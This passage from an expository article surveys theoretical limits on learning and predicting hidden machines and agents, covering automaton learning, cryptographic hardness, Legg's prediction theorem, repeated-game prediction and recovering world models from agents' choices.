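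The learner's second proposal has two states, and each b switches between them. It still accepts nothing, so the teacher can return bbb again. The error this time is returning to the start state after bb. The hidden machine accepts bbb but not b, so the learner adds a third state for bb. Membership queries then show that the state after bbb differs from all three, so the learner adds a fourth without another counterexample.

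By now the learner has this record, in which 1 means that the machine accepts the whole string:

| String read so far | Adding nothing | Adding b | Adding bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bb | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bbb | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a state. To find where a symbol leads, the learner adds it to the string and looks for the matching row. The row for bbbb is 0, 0, 0, so a fourth b leads back to the start, and adding an a never changes the row. The learner's third proposal is correct, and by then it has made membership queries on 19 different strings.

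Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so the learner needs at most m proposals to identify a machine with m states. If the input alphabet has k symbols and the longest counterexample has length n, the learner makes at most about m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n membership queries. For the 22-state lock, with counterexamples of 20 digits, that is fewer than 1,600 queries, whereas trying every combination could take over a million.

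However, the teacher does the hardest part. The learner would first propose a machine that always outputs 0 for the lock, and the only possible counterexample is the combination itself. Without a teacher, the learner has to guess the combination, so membership queries alone can't identify every small machine in a reasonable number of steps, even if the learner knows how many states there are.

An observer of a real system rarely has such a teacher, but can test a proposal on random strings instead. If a proposal is wrong on at least 1% of the strings that turn up, it has less than a 1% chance of passing 459 independent tests. The result is probably almost right, rather than exact, for strings of the kind tested. "Always outputs 0" would almost certainly pass, because it is wrong on so few of those strings.

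The algorithm has still proved useful. Fisman's *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* describes many applications in system design and verification, and researchers have used a related kind of query to recover world models from agents. The algorithm is practical when the number of states is manageable, but the chess engine with a gigabyte of memory has so many states that even a number of queries proportional to the number of states would be infeasible.

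### Finding the smallest machine that fits a record

A passive observer has a list of strings and the machine's response to each, and cannot ask for more. Many machines will fit the list. A natural choice is the one with the fewest states, on the assumption that a simpler explanation is more likely to predict the machine's responses to new strings correctly.

Finding the smallest machine that fits the observed inputs and outputs is very hard. In 1978 E. Mark Gold proved that deciding whether a machine of a given size fits them is NP-complete. A proposed machine is quick to check, but a method guaranteed to find one quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than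 some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Accepting a small machine instead of the smallest doesn't help much. In *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial*, Pitt and Warmuth (1993) proved that, assuming P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a machine with fewer than opt^k states, where opt is the number of states in the smallest machine that fits and k is any fixed power. The result still holds if the answer may take certain other forms, such as a grammar.

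Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014) showed in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* that, for a record of size n, no fast method can guarantee to come within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest machine, however small ε > 0 is. A machine that memorises the record, with one state for every beginning of every string in it, is already within a factor of about n. In the worst case, then, a fast method can guarantee hardly any improvement over memorising.

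These failures come from the observer's limited computing power. An observer with unlimited time could list all the machines in order of size and stop at the first that fits the record. That machine might still be wrong about new strings, but only because the record didn't contain enough information to rule it out.

The difficulty also depends on which strings the record contains. If it covers every string up to a sufficient length, a method by Boris Trakhtenbrot and Yan Barzdin finds the smallest machine in time polynomial in the size of the record. Such a record is enormous, because the number of strings doubles with each extra binary digit. Angluin showed that if even a small fixed fraction of those strings is missing, the problem is NP-complete again. It also remains hard when the record is a single long run with the output after each symbol, which is all that someone watching one machine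 at work would have.

The results on smallest machines don't show that prediction is hard, because an observer who only wants to predict the machine could use a larger description, perhaps in a completely different form. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) gives an example using rules of the form "either all of these conditions hold, or all of those do". Learning such a rule from examples is NP-hard if the learner must state the answer in the same form, but there is a fast method if the learner may use a richer form.

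### Machines that work like ciphers

Kearns and Valiant proved that prediction is hard for some small machines too, if certain codes are secure. In their argument, Bob sends messages to Alice while Eve listens in. In the RSA cipher, Alice chooses two large prime numbers and publishes their product N along with a number e. To send her a number x, Bob raises it to the power e and sends the remainder after division by N. Alice recovers x by raising what she receives to a secret power d and again taking the remainder. She can work out d because she knows the primes.

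With unrealistically small primes, 3 and 11, N is 33. Alice can publish e = 3 and keep d = 7. To send the number 4, Bob computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice computes 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4.

Kearns and Valiant treat Alice's decoding as the hidden machine. Its input is an encrypted number, the public key, and the remainders from squaring the encrypted number repeatedly. Its output is whether the original number was odd or even. This is simple to work out for anyone who knows d. If the encrypted number is 31, the remainders are 31, 4 and 16. Since d is 7, which is 1 + 2 + 4, Alice multiplies all three remainders to get 1,984. This leaves a remainder of 4, so the original number was even.

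Eve can make as many examples of the machine's behaviour as she likes by picking numbers, noting whether each is odd or even, and encrypting them with the public key. If there were a fast method for learning such machines from examples, she could run it on hers and then predict whether the numbers in Bob's real messages were odd or even. An earlier theorem shows that anyone who can do this even slightly better than chance can recover the whole message. A fast learning method would therefore break RSA.

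The result holds however the learner represents what it has learned, as long as that representation is quick to use. Kearns and Valiant first prove it for logical formulas of modest size. A translation by Pitt and Warmuth then extends it to finite automata of modest size, including ones that accept only strings of a single fixed length.

Eve fails because her computing time is limited. The public key already determines the two primes, so with unlimited time she could factor N and decode everything. Kearns and Valiant contrast this with the one-time pad, where Alice and Bob meet beforehand and share a long list of random bits. Bob encrypts each bit of his message by flipping it if the next bit on the list is 1 and leaving it alone if it is 0. Every possible message is then equally likely to produce what Eve sees, so no observer could learn anything about the message from it, even with unlimited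 computing power.

Alice is far better than Eve at decoding because she has one number that Eve lacks. She may be no more intelligent than Eve, and her computer may be no faster.

The theorem concerns machines and examples that Kearns and Valiant designed to be hard, so it doesn't show that a typical small machine is hard. It also depends on the security of particular codes, though they gave versions based on two other problems, one of which is factoring numbers that are the product of two primes of a certain type. Fast methods for breaking the codes and solving both of the other problems would remove the grounds for the conclusion.

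Angluin's algorithm can learn the same finite automata with random examples in place of the teacher, if the observer can also choose strings and see the responses. The results are consistent because choosing a string amounts to asking Alice to decode it, and Eve can't do that. Kearns and Valiant point out that membership queries therefore provably add to a learner's power, under the same assumptions about codes.

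Some classes of machine are hard to learn even with queries. Cryptographers have designed codes that stay secure even when an attacker can get messages of their choice decoded. Angluin and Kharitonov's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* uses these codes to show that, under similar assumptions, no fast method can predict logical formulas from examples, even with membership queries. The same holds for combinations of finite automata and for threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which Kearns and Valiant describe as a simplified form of neural network. An observer who can learn each of several machines by querying it separately may therefore be unable to learn a box that contains all of them and outputs 1 only when they all accept.

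### What an outside observer can call the mechanism

Even if none of these obstacles arises and the observer determines the machine's behaviour completely, it cannot tell Moore's original machine from the five-state version. Calude and colleagues prove that merging all the states that respond alike produces the smallest machine with the same behaviour, and that any other machine with that size and behaviour is identical apart from the names of its states. The observer can therefore always aim to find this smallest machine, but it is the same for both versions, because merging B and E in the five-state version gives back the original table.

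Each state of this smallest machine stands for all the input histories after which it would respond identically to any further input. Fisman describes this correspondence, which learning algorithms rely on. The states are therefore also not quite parts of the box. In the machine that counts b's, one state stands for every string in which the number of b's leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as b, ab and bbbbb. The box itself might contain a wheel with four positions, a pair of switches, or a clerk who writes down the whole string and recounts the b's each time. All three produce the same outputs, so no experiment of Moore's kind can tell them apart.

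An observer with a stopwatch might do better, because the clerk will get slower as the string gets longer. Response time is then an extra output, which may distinguish machines that otherwise give the same outputs for every input.

"Simplest" can also mean more than one thing. A machine that accepts strings whose length is a multiple of a million needs a million states, but a one-line program can describe it. The machine with the fewest states may also be a poor guide to how someone built the box. Engineers often connect several small machines in a chain, where each one's outputs are the next one's inputs. Multiplying the numbers of states in the parts gives the number in the whole, so a six-state machine might combine a two-state machine with a three-state one, but a five-state machine can't be a chain of smaller ones. Chang warns that merging states can destroy the simplest way of building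 a machine from smaller units. If a six-state chain contains one redundant state, an observer who correctly finds the smallest equivalent machine will get one with five states, which shows no sign of the two original units.

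## How complex a predictor has to be

Kearns and Valiant's ciphers defeat observers with too little computing time. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) examines how complex a program with unlimited time, memory and data must be to predict every sequence up to a given level of complexity.

A predictor in this sense is a program that reads a finite string of bits and guesses the next one. It must always produce a guess, however long that takes. Each sequence to be predicted is infinite and is the output of some program. A predictor learns a sequence if every guess after some point is correct, even if nobody knows when that point has come.

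### The inversion argument

One predictor guesses 1 for the first bit and then always guesses the last bit it read. It gets every bit wrong if each bit is the opposite of its guess. The first bit is therefore 0. The predictor then guesses 0, so the next bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0, and the sequence continues as 0101….

The same recipe works against any predictor p. At each step, run p on the sequence so far and output the opposite of its guess:

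x₁ = 1 − p(empty string), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), …

A program for this sequence needs a copy of p and a few lines that flip each guess and feed the result back to p. If K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of p, the sequence has complexity at most K(p) + c, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p. Every predictor therefore fails completely on some sequence hardly more complex than itself.

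A different predictor, which always guesses the opposite of the last bit, will learn 0101…, but the same recipe produces a sequence that it always gets wrong, an endless run of identical bits.

Guessing at random doesn't help the predictor much. The inverting program can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess 1 and then output the bit it is less likely to guess, so the predictor does no better than chance. Solomonoff induction learns every computable sequence. The argument doesn't apply to it because it is uncomputable, so no program can contain a copy of it and flip its guesses.

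### Predicting everything up to a limit

Legg's main theorem follows in a few lines. Suppose p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. It doesn't learn its own inverted sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. But the inverted sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c, so

n < K(p) + c.

If c were 50 bits, a predictor that could learn every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits would need a complexity of more than 9,950 bits.

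This limit is nearly exact, because a predictor only slightly more complex than n can eventually predict every sequence produced by a program of n bits or fewer. For n = 10, there are 2,047 such programs. Some stop or get stuck, and the remaining h produce output forever. To guess the bit after the first k, the predictor runs all 2,047 at once until h of them have each produced k + 1 bits. It then finds one whose first k bits match the observed sequence and copies its next bit, using a fixed order to choose if several match. Once k is large enough, only the h endless programs get that far, and the ones that still match all generate the true sequence. The predictor needs only about n + 1 bits to store h, plus a little code.

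No general method can calculate h. Legg's proof shows that the predictor exists but gives no practical way to build one for large n. He also proves that, in any given consistent system of axioms, there is a value of n beyond which nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns everything up to n. If such proofs existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs and output the first predictor proved to do this. The program would need only some fixed code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write, so it would describe the predictor in far fewer bits than the theorem allows. For reasonable choices of axioms, Legg puts the cut-off at around n = 1,000.

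There are individual sequences that no simple predictor can learn to predict. One such sequence can be built using a new predictor that always follows whichever predictor shorter than n bits has made the fewest mistakes so far. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what the new predictor predicts. The current leader therefore makes a mistake at every step and may lose its lead to another. Since there are only finitely many predictors shorter than n bits, each of them makes infinitely many mistakes. The sequence has a complexity of only about n plus a few times log₂ n.

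### What simple predictors can learn

The theorem is about learning *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A simple predictor can learn some sequences much more complex than itself. If a sequence starts with a million coin flips and continues with zeros forever, its complexity is about a million bits, but a one-line program that always guesses 0 will make no mistakes after the coin flips end. A slightly longer program that looks for repetition can learn any sequence that repeats one string forever, however long and random that string is.

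A more important exception is sequences that can be computed quickly enough. Legg shows that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of length n or less for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It then copies the next bit from the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. Any sequence that only complex predictors can learn must therefore be extremely slow to compute.

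No physical agent could keep generating a sequence that slow, so one short program could in principle learn to predict any deterministic agent in a computable environment. But after only 100 bits, this program would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. The obstacle for real observers is their limited computing power, as it is with ciphers, rather than the length of the predictor.

The inversion argument also works with time limits. Flipping a bit takes almost no time, so any predictor that has to answer within a second fails on some sequence that takes only slightly more than a second per bit to generate.

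### Whether this applies to smarter agents

Legg's theorem gives only weak support to the claim that people can't predict minds smarter than their own, because it compares the lengths of programs, not their capabilities. The inverting program can be useless at everything else. Suppose someone writes a program to predict which of two lamps a box will light next, and the box contains a copy of that program and always lights the lamp that the copy doesn't predict. The prediction will be wrong every time, but the box is not smarter than the person who wrote the program.

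Legg's theorem also doesn't rule out predicting a particular stronger agent. A predictor that runs the agent's own program is only slightly longer than that program, and a much shorter one may be enough if the agent's behaviour is regular. Vinge's law and the principle that grew out of it rest on a different argument, which the theorem doesn't affect.

Inversion matters when an agent has both a reason to be unpredictable and a good model of the observer. A chess engine looking for the best move has no particular reason to avoid the move the club player expects. A poker player often benefits from being unpredictable, and one who can work out what an opponent expects can act as the inverting program.

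### Two rational players

Even perfect reasoners can fail to predict each other when each is also trying to surprise the other. Foster and Young (2001) use matching pennies as their example in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. Each day, A and B both show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they don't. If the prize is a dollar, the game has one Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone), in which each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability. Neither can then predict the other's next coin, but each can predict the other's probabilities, which is all Foster and Young require for successful prediction.

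The players then play for treats instead of a dollar. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, a milkshake. When the coins differ, A buys B either a coke or a bag of chips. Each player knows their own tastes but not the other's.

Suppose B seems to be alternating, so A predicts tails. A will certainly play tails. If B is a good predictor, B will expect this and play heads, making A's prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random, and a rational player does that only when both options are worth exactly the same. For example, suppose B values the coke at 0.98 and the chips at 1.03, and would pay 1 to avoid buying the ice cream and 1.01 to avoid buying the milkshake. B is then indifferent only if A plays heads with probability exactly 34/67, or about 0.507. If that probability is 0.51, B should always play tails.

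On any given day, B's prediction can take only finitely many values, because there are only finitely many possible records of play. If B's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that any of those values makes B exactly indifferent is zero. At least one player must therefore be predicting badly.

This version assumes that the players care only about the present day. Foster and Young's theorem drops that assumption and allows any prior beliefs and any method of learning from the actions the players see. It applies to two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, if every equilibrium requires both players to use all their actions with positive probability. The payoffs change slightly at random before the first round, and each player sees only their own payoffs. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that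 their average squared error doesn't shrink to zero.

To see why, suppose both players predicted well. Neither could then expect more than a tiny profit from the rest of the game. If one were almost certain to play heads, the other would foresee it and make a larger profit, so both would have to choose at random for many rounds in a row. That again requires exact indifference, which has probability zero.

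Prediction fails here even though both players are perfectly rational, and more rounds don't help. Each player acts on a prediction, the other sees the action and changes their behaviour, and the prediction stops being true. Someone who only watches, such as a club player reading an archive of engine games, is in a better position because they don't affect the play. Foster and Young also point out that the two players' average behaviour may be quite regular, and under one simple learning rule the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium. The result also assumes that players act on even the smallest difference in value, so it doesn't cover players who choose at random between nearly equal options.

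### Beliefs that include the truth

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a condition under which rational players learn to predict each other. Each player starts with a probability for every strategy the opponent might be using and updates by Bayes' rule. If the player assigns any probability above zero to the opponent's actual strategy, a condition known as a "grain of truth", the player's predictions become accurate with probability one.

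Suppose the player initially gives the opponent's true strategy a probability of 1/1,000. Then, however long the game runs, the probability the player gives to the record of the opponent's moves is at least 1/1,000 of its probability under the true strategy. If the player kept making bad predictions, this ratio would eventually fall below 1/1,000, so the player can't keep making them.

John Nachbar pointed out that the condition is hard to satisfy for both players at once, although it looks mild. Suppose each player of matching pennies believes that the other is tossing a biased coin and tries to learn the bias. The best response to such a belief is almost always to play heads or tails with certainty. So neither player is tossing a coin, and each has assigned probability zero to the strategy the other is using.

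The repeated prisoner's dilemma is one of the small cases in which both players' beliefs about each other can include the truth. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects before then, and will defect forever after that. The best response to this belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's actual strategy can be among those the other considers possible. It is difficult to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

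*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gave the first general answer, using a device called a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrected and extended that answer. The players are programs that can toss coins and ask the oracle questions such as "Is the probability that this program outputs heads greater than p?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

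The random answers block the inversion argument. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output heads than tails, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output tails, so the answer would be false. Always answering no fails in the same way. The only consistent behaviour is for the oracle to answer yes half the time, because the program then outputs heads with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

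With such an oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. Ordinary Bayesian players who know the game and repeat it forever end up close to a Nash equilibrium. If the game is unknown, however, a Bayesian player may avoid exploring because it seems too dangerous, and so never learn to act well. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Over time, the probability that each player is doing almost as well as possible against the others approaches one.

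This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, because Wyeth and colleagues consider only computable payoffs, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range is almost never computable. The oracle also has to assign probabilities to programs that might never finish, and these probabilities can be set so that two options are exactly equal in value.

The result's relevance to real agents is less clear. A program can approximate some reflective oracles, with answers that eventually converge, but it can't determine how close it has come. All the players must also use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues admit is hard to justify, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a related construction, also with a shared oracle, for agents that are part of the universe they are predicting. It proves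 that a predictor can take into account universes containing other agents that use the same predictor, even with Solomonoff's preference for simple hypotheses.

### How much larger a player must be

Game theorists have also measured how much advantage one player needs to predict another. Each player picks a finite automaton like Moore's machines, possibly at random, and the two automata play each other forever. An automaton's size is its number of states.

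Elchanan Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991) shows that a player with moderately more states than its opponent has almost no advantage in a zero-sum game. In matching pennies, a player with 1,000 states can toss a coin 1,000 times beforehand, store the results and play them in a loop. An opponent with a million states is in one of those states when each loop starts. From any given starting state, its chance of guessing at least 60% of the 1,000 flips correctly is at most about two in a billion, so the chance that at least one of the million states would do so well is at most about 0.2%.

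As the machines grow, the larger one's advantage disappears unless its size grows roughly exponentially with the smaller one's. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) finds the threshold for full prediction, which in matching pennies is about 2ᵏ states against an opponent with k states. With 2.001ᵏ states, the larger player wins nearly every round once k is large enough, and with 1.999ᵏ it still does almost as well. How much it can gain with far fewer states, such as 1.2ᵏ, was still an open question. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) proves that a single machine whose number of states is 2ᵏ times a polynomial in k beats every k-state machine in all but finitely many rounds.

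For k = 1,000, the threshold is about 10³⁰¹ states, but a machine with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states needs only 1,000 bits of memory, or 125 bytes. The smaller machine needs about 10 bits to keep track of its place in the loop, because its coin flips are built into its design, while the larger machine has to store them in memory. Legg's simple program for learning repeated strings doesn't contradict Ben-Porath, because although the program is short, its memory grows with the length of the string, and counting states includes memory.

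Prediction takes time too. Neyman and Spencer report that a player with enough states can fully exploit a k-state opponent if the number of rounds grows faster than k log k. They also mention a conjecture that no advantage is possible if the number of rounds grows more slowly than that.

### When the smaller player gains

In matching pennies, the player who can predict the other wins, but in other games being easy to predict may be an advantage. Gilboa and Samet's *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (1989) considers a player with no limits facing a finite automaton. They assume that the automaton can always return to any state, so no early mistake has permanent consequences. The unlimited player then has a dominant strategy, one that does as well as possible in the long run against every such machine. But the weaker player can sometimes exploit this to "blackmail"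 the stronger one.

Suppose the two play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The weaker player chooses a machine with 12 states that alternates between defecting and cooperating as long as the stronger player cooperates. If the stronger player defects, the machine defects for ten rounds and then starts again.

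The stronger player can work all this out. Its best response is to always cooperate, which earns it an average of 1.5 per round. Defecting brings one extra point immediately but then ten rounds at 1 point each, so every other plan earns less. The weaker player averages 3.5, more than it would get if both always cooperated. It gains this advantage because the stronger player can adapt to a machine that can't change its behaviour. If the stronger player were known to refuse such terms, the weaker one would have no reason to choose this machine, but refusing would not be the best response once the machine was running.

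A player gains nothing from such a threat in a zero-sum game. Gilboa and Samet show that the unlimited player can reduce any finite automaton's payoff to what the automaton could guarantee itself if its opponent always knew its next move.

The type of game also affects how quickly the stronger player can learn. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* describes a machine for the prisoner's dilemma that defects until its opponent plays a secret sequence of moves, like the combination lock in automata theory. With n states, it can force any opponent to spend about 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds searching. In matching pennies, a machine cannot reward or punish earlier moves, because the best available payoff is the same in every round. Each round the stronger player loses also gives it a counterexample to its current model, which Angluin's learner would need a teacher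 to provide. Fortnow and Whang show that a fast program can then learn to beat any finite automaton in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the automaton's size. The program only needs to identify enough of the automaton to find a cycle of moves that always wins.

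## Inferring an agent's picture of the world from its choices

Someone who can't predict a stronger agent's actions may still be able to infer what results it expects from them. These expectations make up its world model, which may be explicit, like a map the agent consults, or only implicit in what it does. Suppose a maintenance robot can complete its task by either repairing a broken machine or fetching an engineer. If it goes for the engineer without touching the machine, it probably expects a repair to fail.

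*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate model of its environment if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. An observer can recover that model from the agent's choices without looking inside it.

### Either-or questions

The theorem is about agents that accept goals as instructions. A goal consists of one or more sequences of steps, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action. The agent succeeds if it completes any one of the sequences in order. The goal's depth n is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

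The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability. If the best possible agent reaches a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 reaches it at least 60% of the time.

Suppose an observer wants to know how likely the robot thinks a stopped machine is to restart when the robot presses the reset button. The observer gives the robot two ways to succeed. It can ring a bell, then press reset on the stopped machine ten times and get at most k restarts, or it can flash a lamp, then press reset ten times and get more than k. The robot cannot influence how many presses work, so its only decision is between the bell and the lamp, and it should choose the one whose result it thinks is more likely. The observer can stop the robot after this first action, because the presses that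 follow add no information about what the robot believes.

The observer repeats the question for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If each press works with probability 0.3, the chance of at most two restarts is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent will therefore flash the lamp for k = 0, 1 and 2 and switch to the bell at k = 3. The observer divides 3 by the ten presses and estimates the probability as 0.3. This estimate is rough, since any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36 would have made the agent switch at the same k.

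A less competent agent may switch at slightly the wrong point. With δ = 0.4, the robot might already choose the bell at k = 2, because the bell's 38% chance of success is just over 0.6 times the lamp's 62%. It can't choose the bell at k = 1, where the bell succeeds 15% of the time and the lamp 85%. The observer's estimate will be either 0.2 or 0.3.

To recover the whole model, the observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome. The observer chooses every question, as with Angluin's queries.

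### Why competence makes the model easier to recover

Each press adds two steps to the goal, one to reach the stopped machine and press the button and one for the outcome. The bell or lamp adds one more, so N presses need a depth of n = 2N + 1. If P is the true probability and P̂ the observer's estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the limit is

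√( 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50 ) = √0.01 = 0.1,

so the estimate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. In this case the guarantee is cautious. A perfect agent with 25 presses would switch at k = 12 or k = 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

A failure rate of 75% doubles the limit to 0.2, and raising the depth to 201 brings it back to 0.1. Even with a failure rate of 99%, the limit is still 0.1 if the agent keeps to that rate for goals of depth 5,001.

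Long goals work so well because they magnify small errors. Suppose a press works 55% of the time but the robot thinks the figure is 45%. The mistake matters little for a single press. But if the robot must bet on whether more than 50 of 101 presses will work, it will bet no and win only about 16% of the time, when betting yes would win about 84%. An agent that does reasonably well at such goals can't be that wrong about the button.

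A more skilled agent makes fewer mistakes, so its world model is easier to infer from its choices, even though its next move is harder to predict.

Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0, the limit is about 0.02, twice the probability. An agent with a limited horizon doesn't need to know much about unlikely outcomes to meet the standard, so the observer can't count on inferring that knowledge from its choices.

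Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether real agents can meet the standard. They consider agents without memory, whose actions depend only on the present state and the goal. They prove that unless such an agent is perfect, some sufficiently long goal will always defeat it, so no limit below 100% on its failure rate holds at every depth. This weakens the claim that a poor agent will yield an accurate model if the goals are long enough. It doesn't refute the claim, because the proof by Richens and colleagues uses only a small set of goals, and the one that defeats the agent may not be among them.

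### Agents that plan only one step

The method recovers nothing useful from an agent that looks only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is perfect at every goal it must achieve immediately after its first action. Asked to restart the machine with a single action, it picks whichever button is more likely to work. If it picks red over blue, the observer learns only that red is at least as likely to work as blue. Both buttons might work almost always or almost never, and if they are equally good then either choice is perfect, so any single probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

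The longer goals avoid this problem because they require the robot to judge whether the button will work more than three times in ten. To do that, it needs to know roughly how often the button works as well as which button is better.

### What the experiments recovered

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Each agent took between 500 and 10,000 random steps, built a model of the world from what it saw and used that model to plan. The method had access only to the agents' choices. The table gives the mean error of the recovered probabilities, with ten agents for each amount of experience.

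| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Longer goals more than halved the error for the most experienced agents but hardly reduced it for the least experienced, probably because the agents answered according to their own models. With longer goals, an observer can estimate an agent's beliefs more precisely, but any mistakes in those beliefs remain in the estimate.

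At every depth, each agent failed completely at some goals, so its δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked, because the agents did well on average. Since all of them planned with an explicit model, the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on agents without one.

### Whose model the observer recovers

The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world, and it gives the observer an approximation of how that world works. An observer who wants to know what the agent *believes* must instead assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model. Richens and colleagues point out that the observer can then use the same questions to recover the agent's model, including its errors.

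The distinction matters to an observer who knows less than the agent. If a system handles some domain better than any human, people might use the first method to extract knowledge they could not collect themselves. Richens and colleagues see this as a way to check the plans of capable systems. It works best for agents that are good at long-term goals, which are also the ones that cause the most concern.

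Neither version shows that the agent consults a model when it decides what to do, since different mechanisms can produce the same choices.

### What the observer needs

This requires more than watching what an agent ordinarily does. The agent has to accept whatever goals the observer sets, which rules out Stockfish, whose only goal is to win at chess. The world must have finitely many states, the agent must see which state the world is in, and the rules must stay the same. It must also be possible to reach any state from any other, or the robot could not try the button again.

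The number of questions grows quickly too. In a world with 20 states and five actions, the observer has to estimate 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. With 25 attempts, it can find each switching point in about five questions by repeatedly halving the range, so it needs about 10,000 questions in total. A world with a million states and five actions would have five trillion probabilities.

An observer who can't choose the goals learns far less. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* calculates how much an observer can learn from an agent pursuing a single goal. The observer starts by treating every possible environment as equally likely, then learns the agent's complete policy and is told that it earns the most reward possible. With s states and a actions, the observer gains s × log₂ a bits of information, for any reward that values some states more than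 others. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits. There are about 95 trillion possible policies, and each is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which is best rules out all but one share. Specifying the environment's transition probabilities exactly would take infinitely many bits, and the observer gains no more bits by watching the same policy for longer.

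The observer also has to know that the agent is competent. Lu and colleagues show that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a different world in which the same choices would have done well. An observer who assumes the agent is competent and fits a model to its choices might recover that imaginary world. Watching the agent carry out its goals is a partial safeguard. If it succeeds at a goal 60% of the time, its failure rate relative to the best possible agent is at most 40%, because no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time. But the observer then has to wait for all the attempts to finish, not just observe the first action.

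Lu and colleagues propose certifying an agent's knowledge one probability at a time, so the agent needs to be competent only at goals that depend on that probability. In their tests, the guaranteed error at a depth of 100 was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the earlier theorem. However, the certificate requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, as a reference, so it suits a developer with a simulator better than an observer who hopes to learn about the world from the agent.

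### Weaker assumptions

Some of the theorem's requirements are unnecessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random and to environments the agent can only partly observe.

Random choices make the observer's job harder. An agent that tossed a fair coin between the bell and the lamp would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. The extended theorem therefore requires a failure rate below 50%. Its guarantee is also weaker, with the limit on the error rising from 0.1 to about 0.18 for P = 0.5, 25 attempts and δ = 0.

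The result for partly observed environments is stranger, because it holds even for an agent to which every state looks the same. With no time limit, such an agent can wander at random until it has pressed the button in the right state as many times as the goal requires, and it may never know that it has succeeded. The only thing it must know is the probability, which it needs for its first decision. Cifuentes notes that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state of the world. It might also fail if slow success counted for less.

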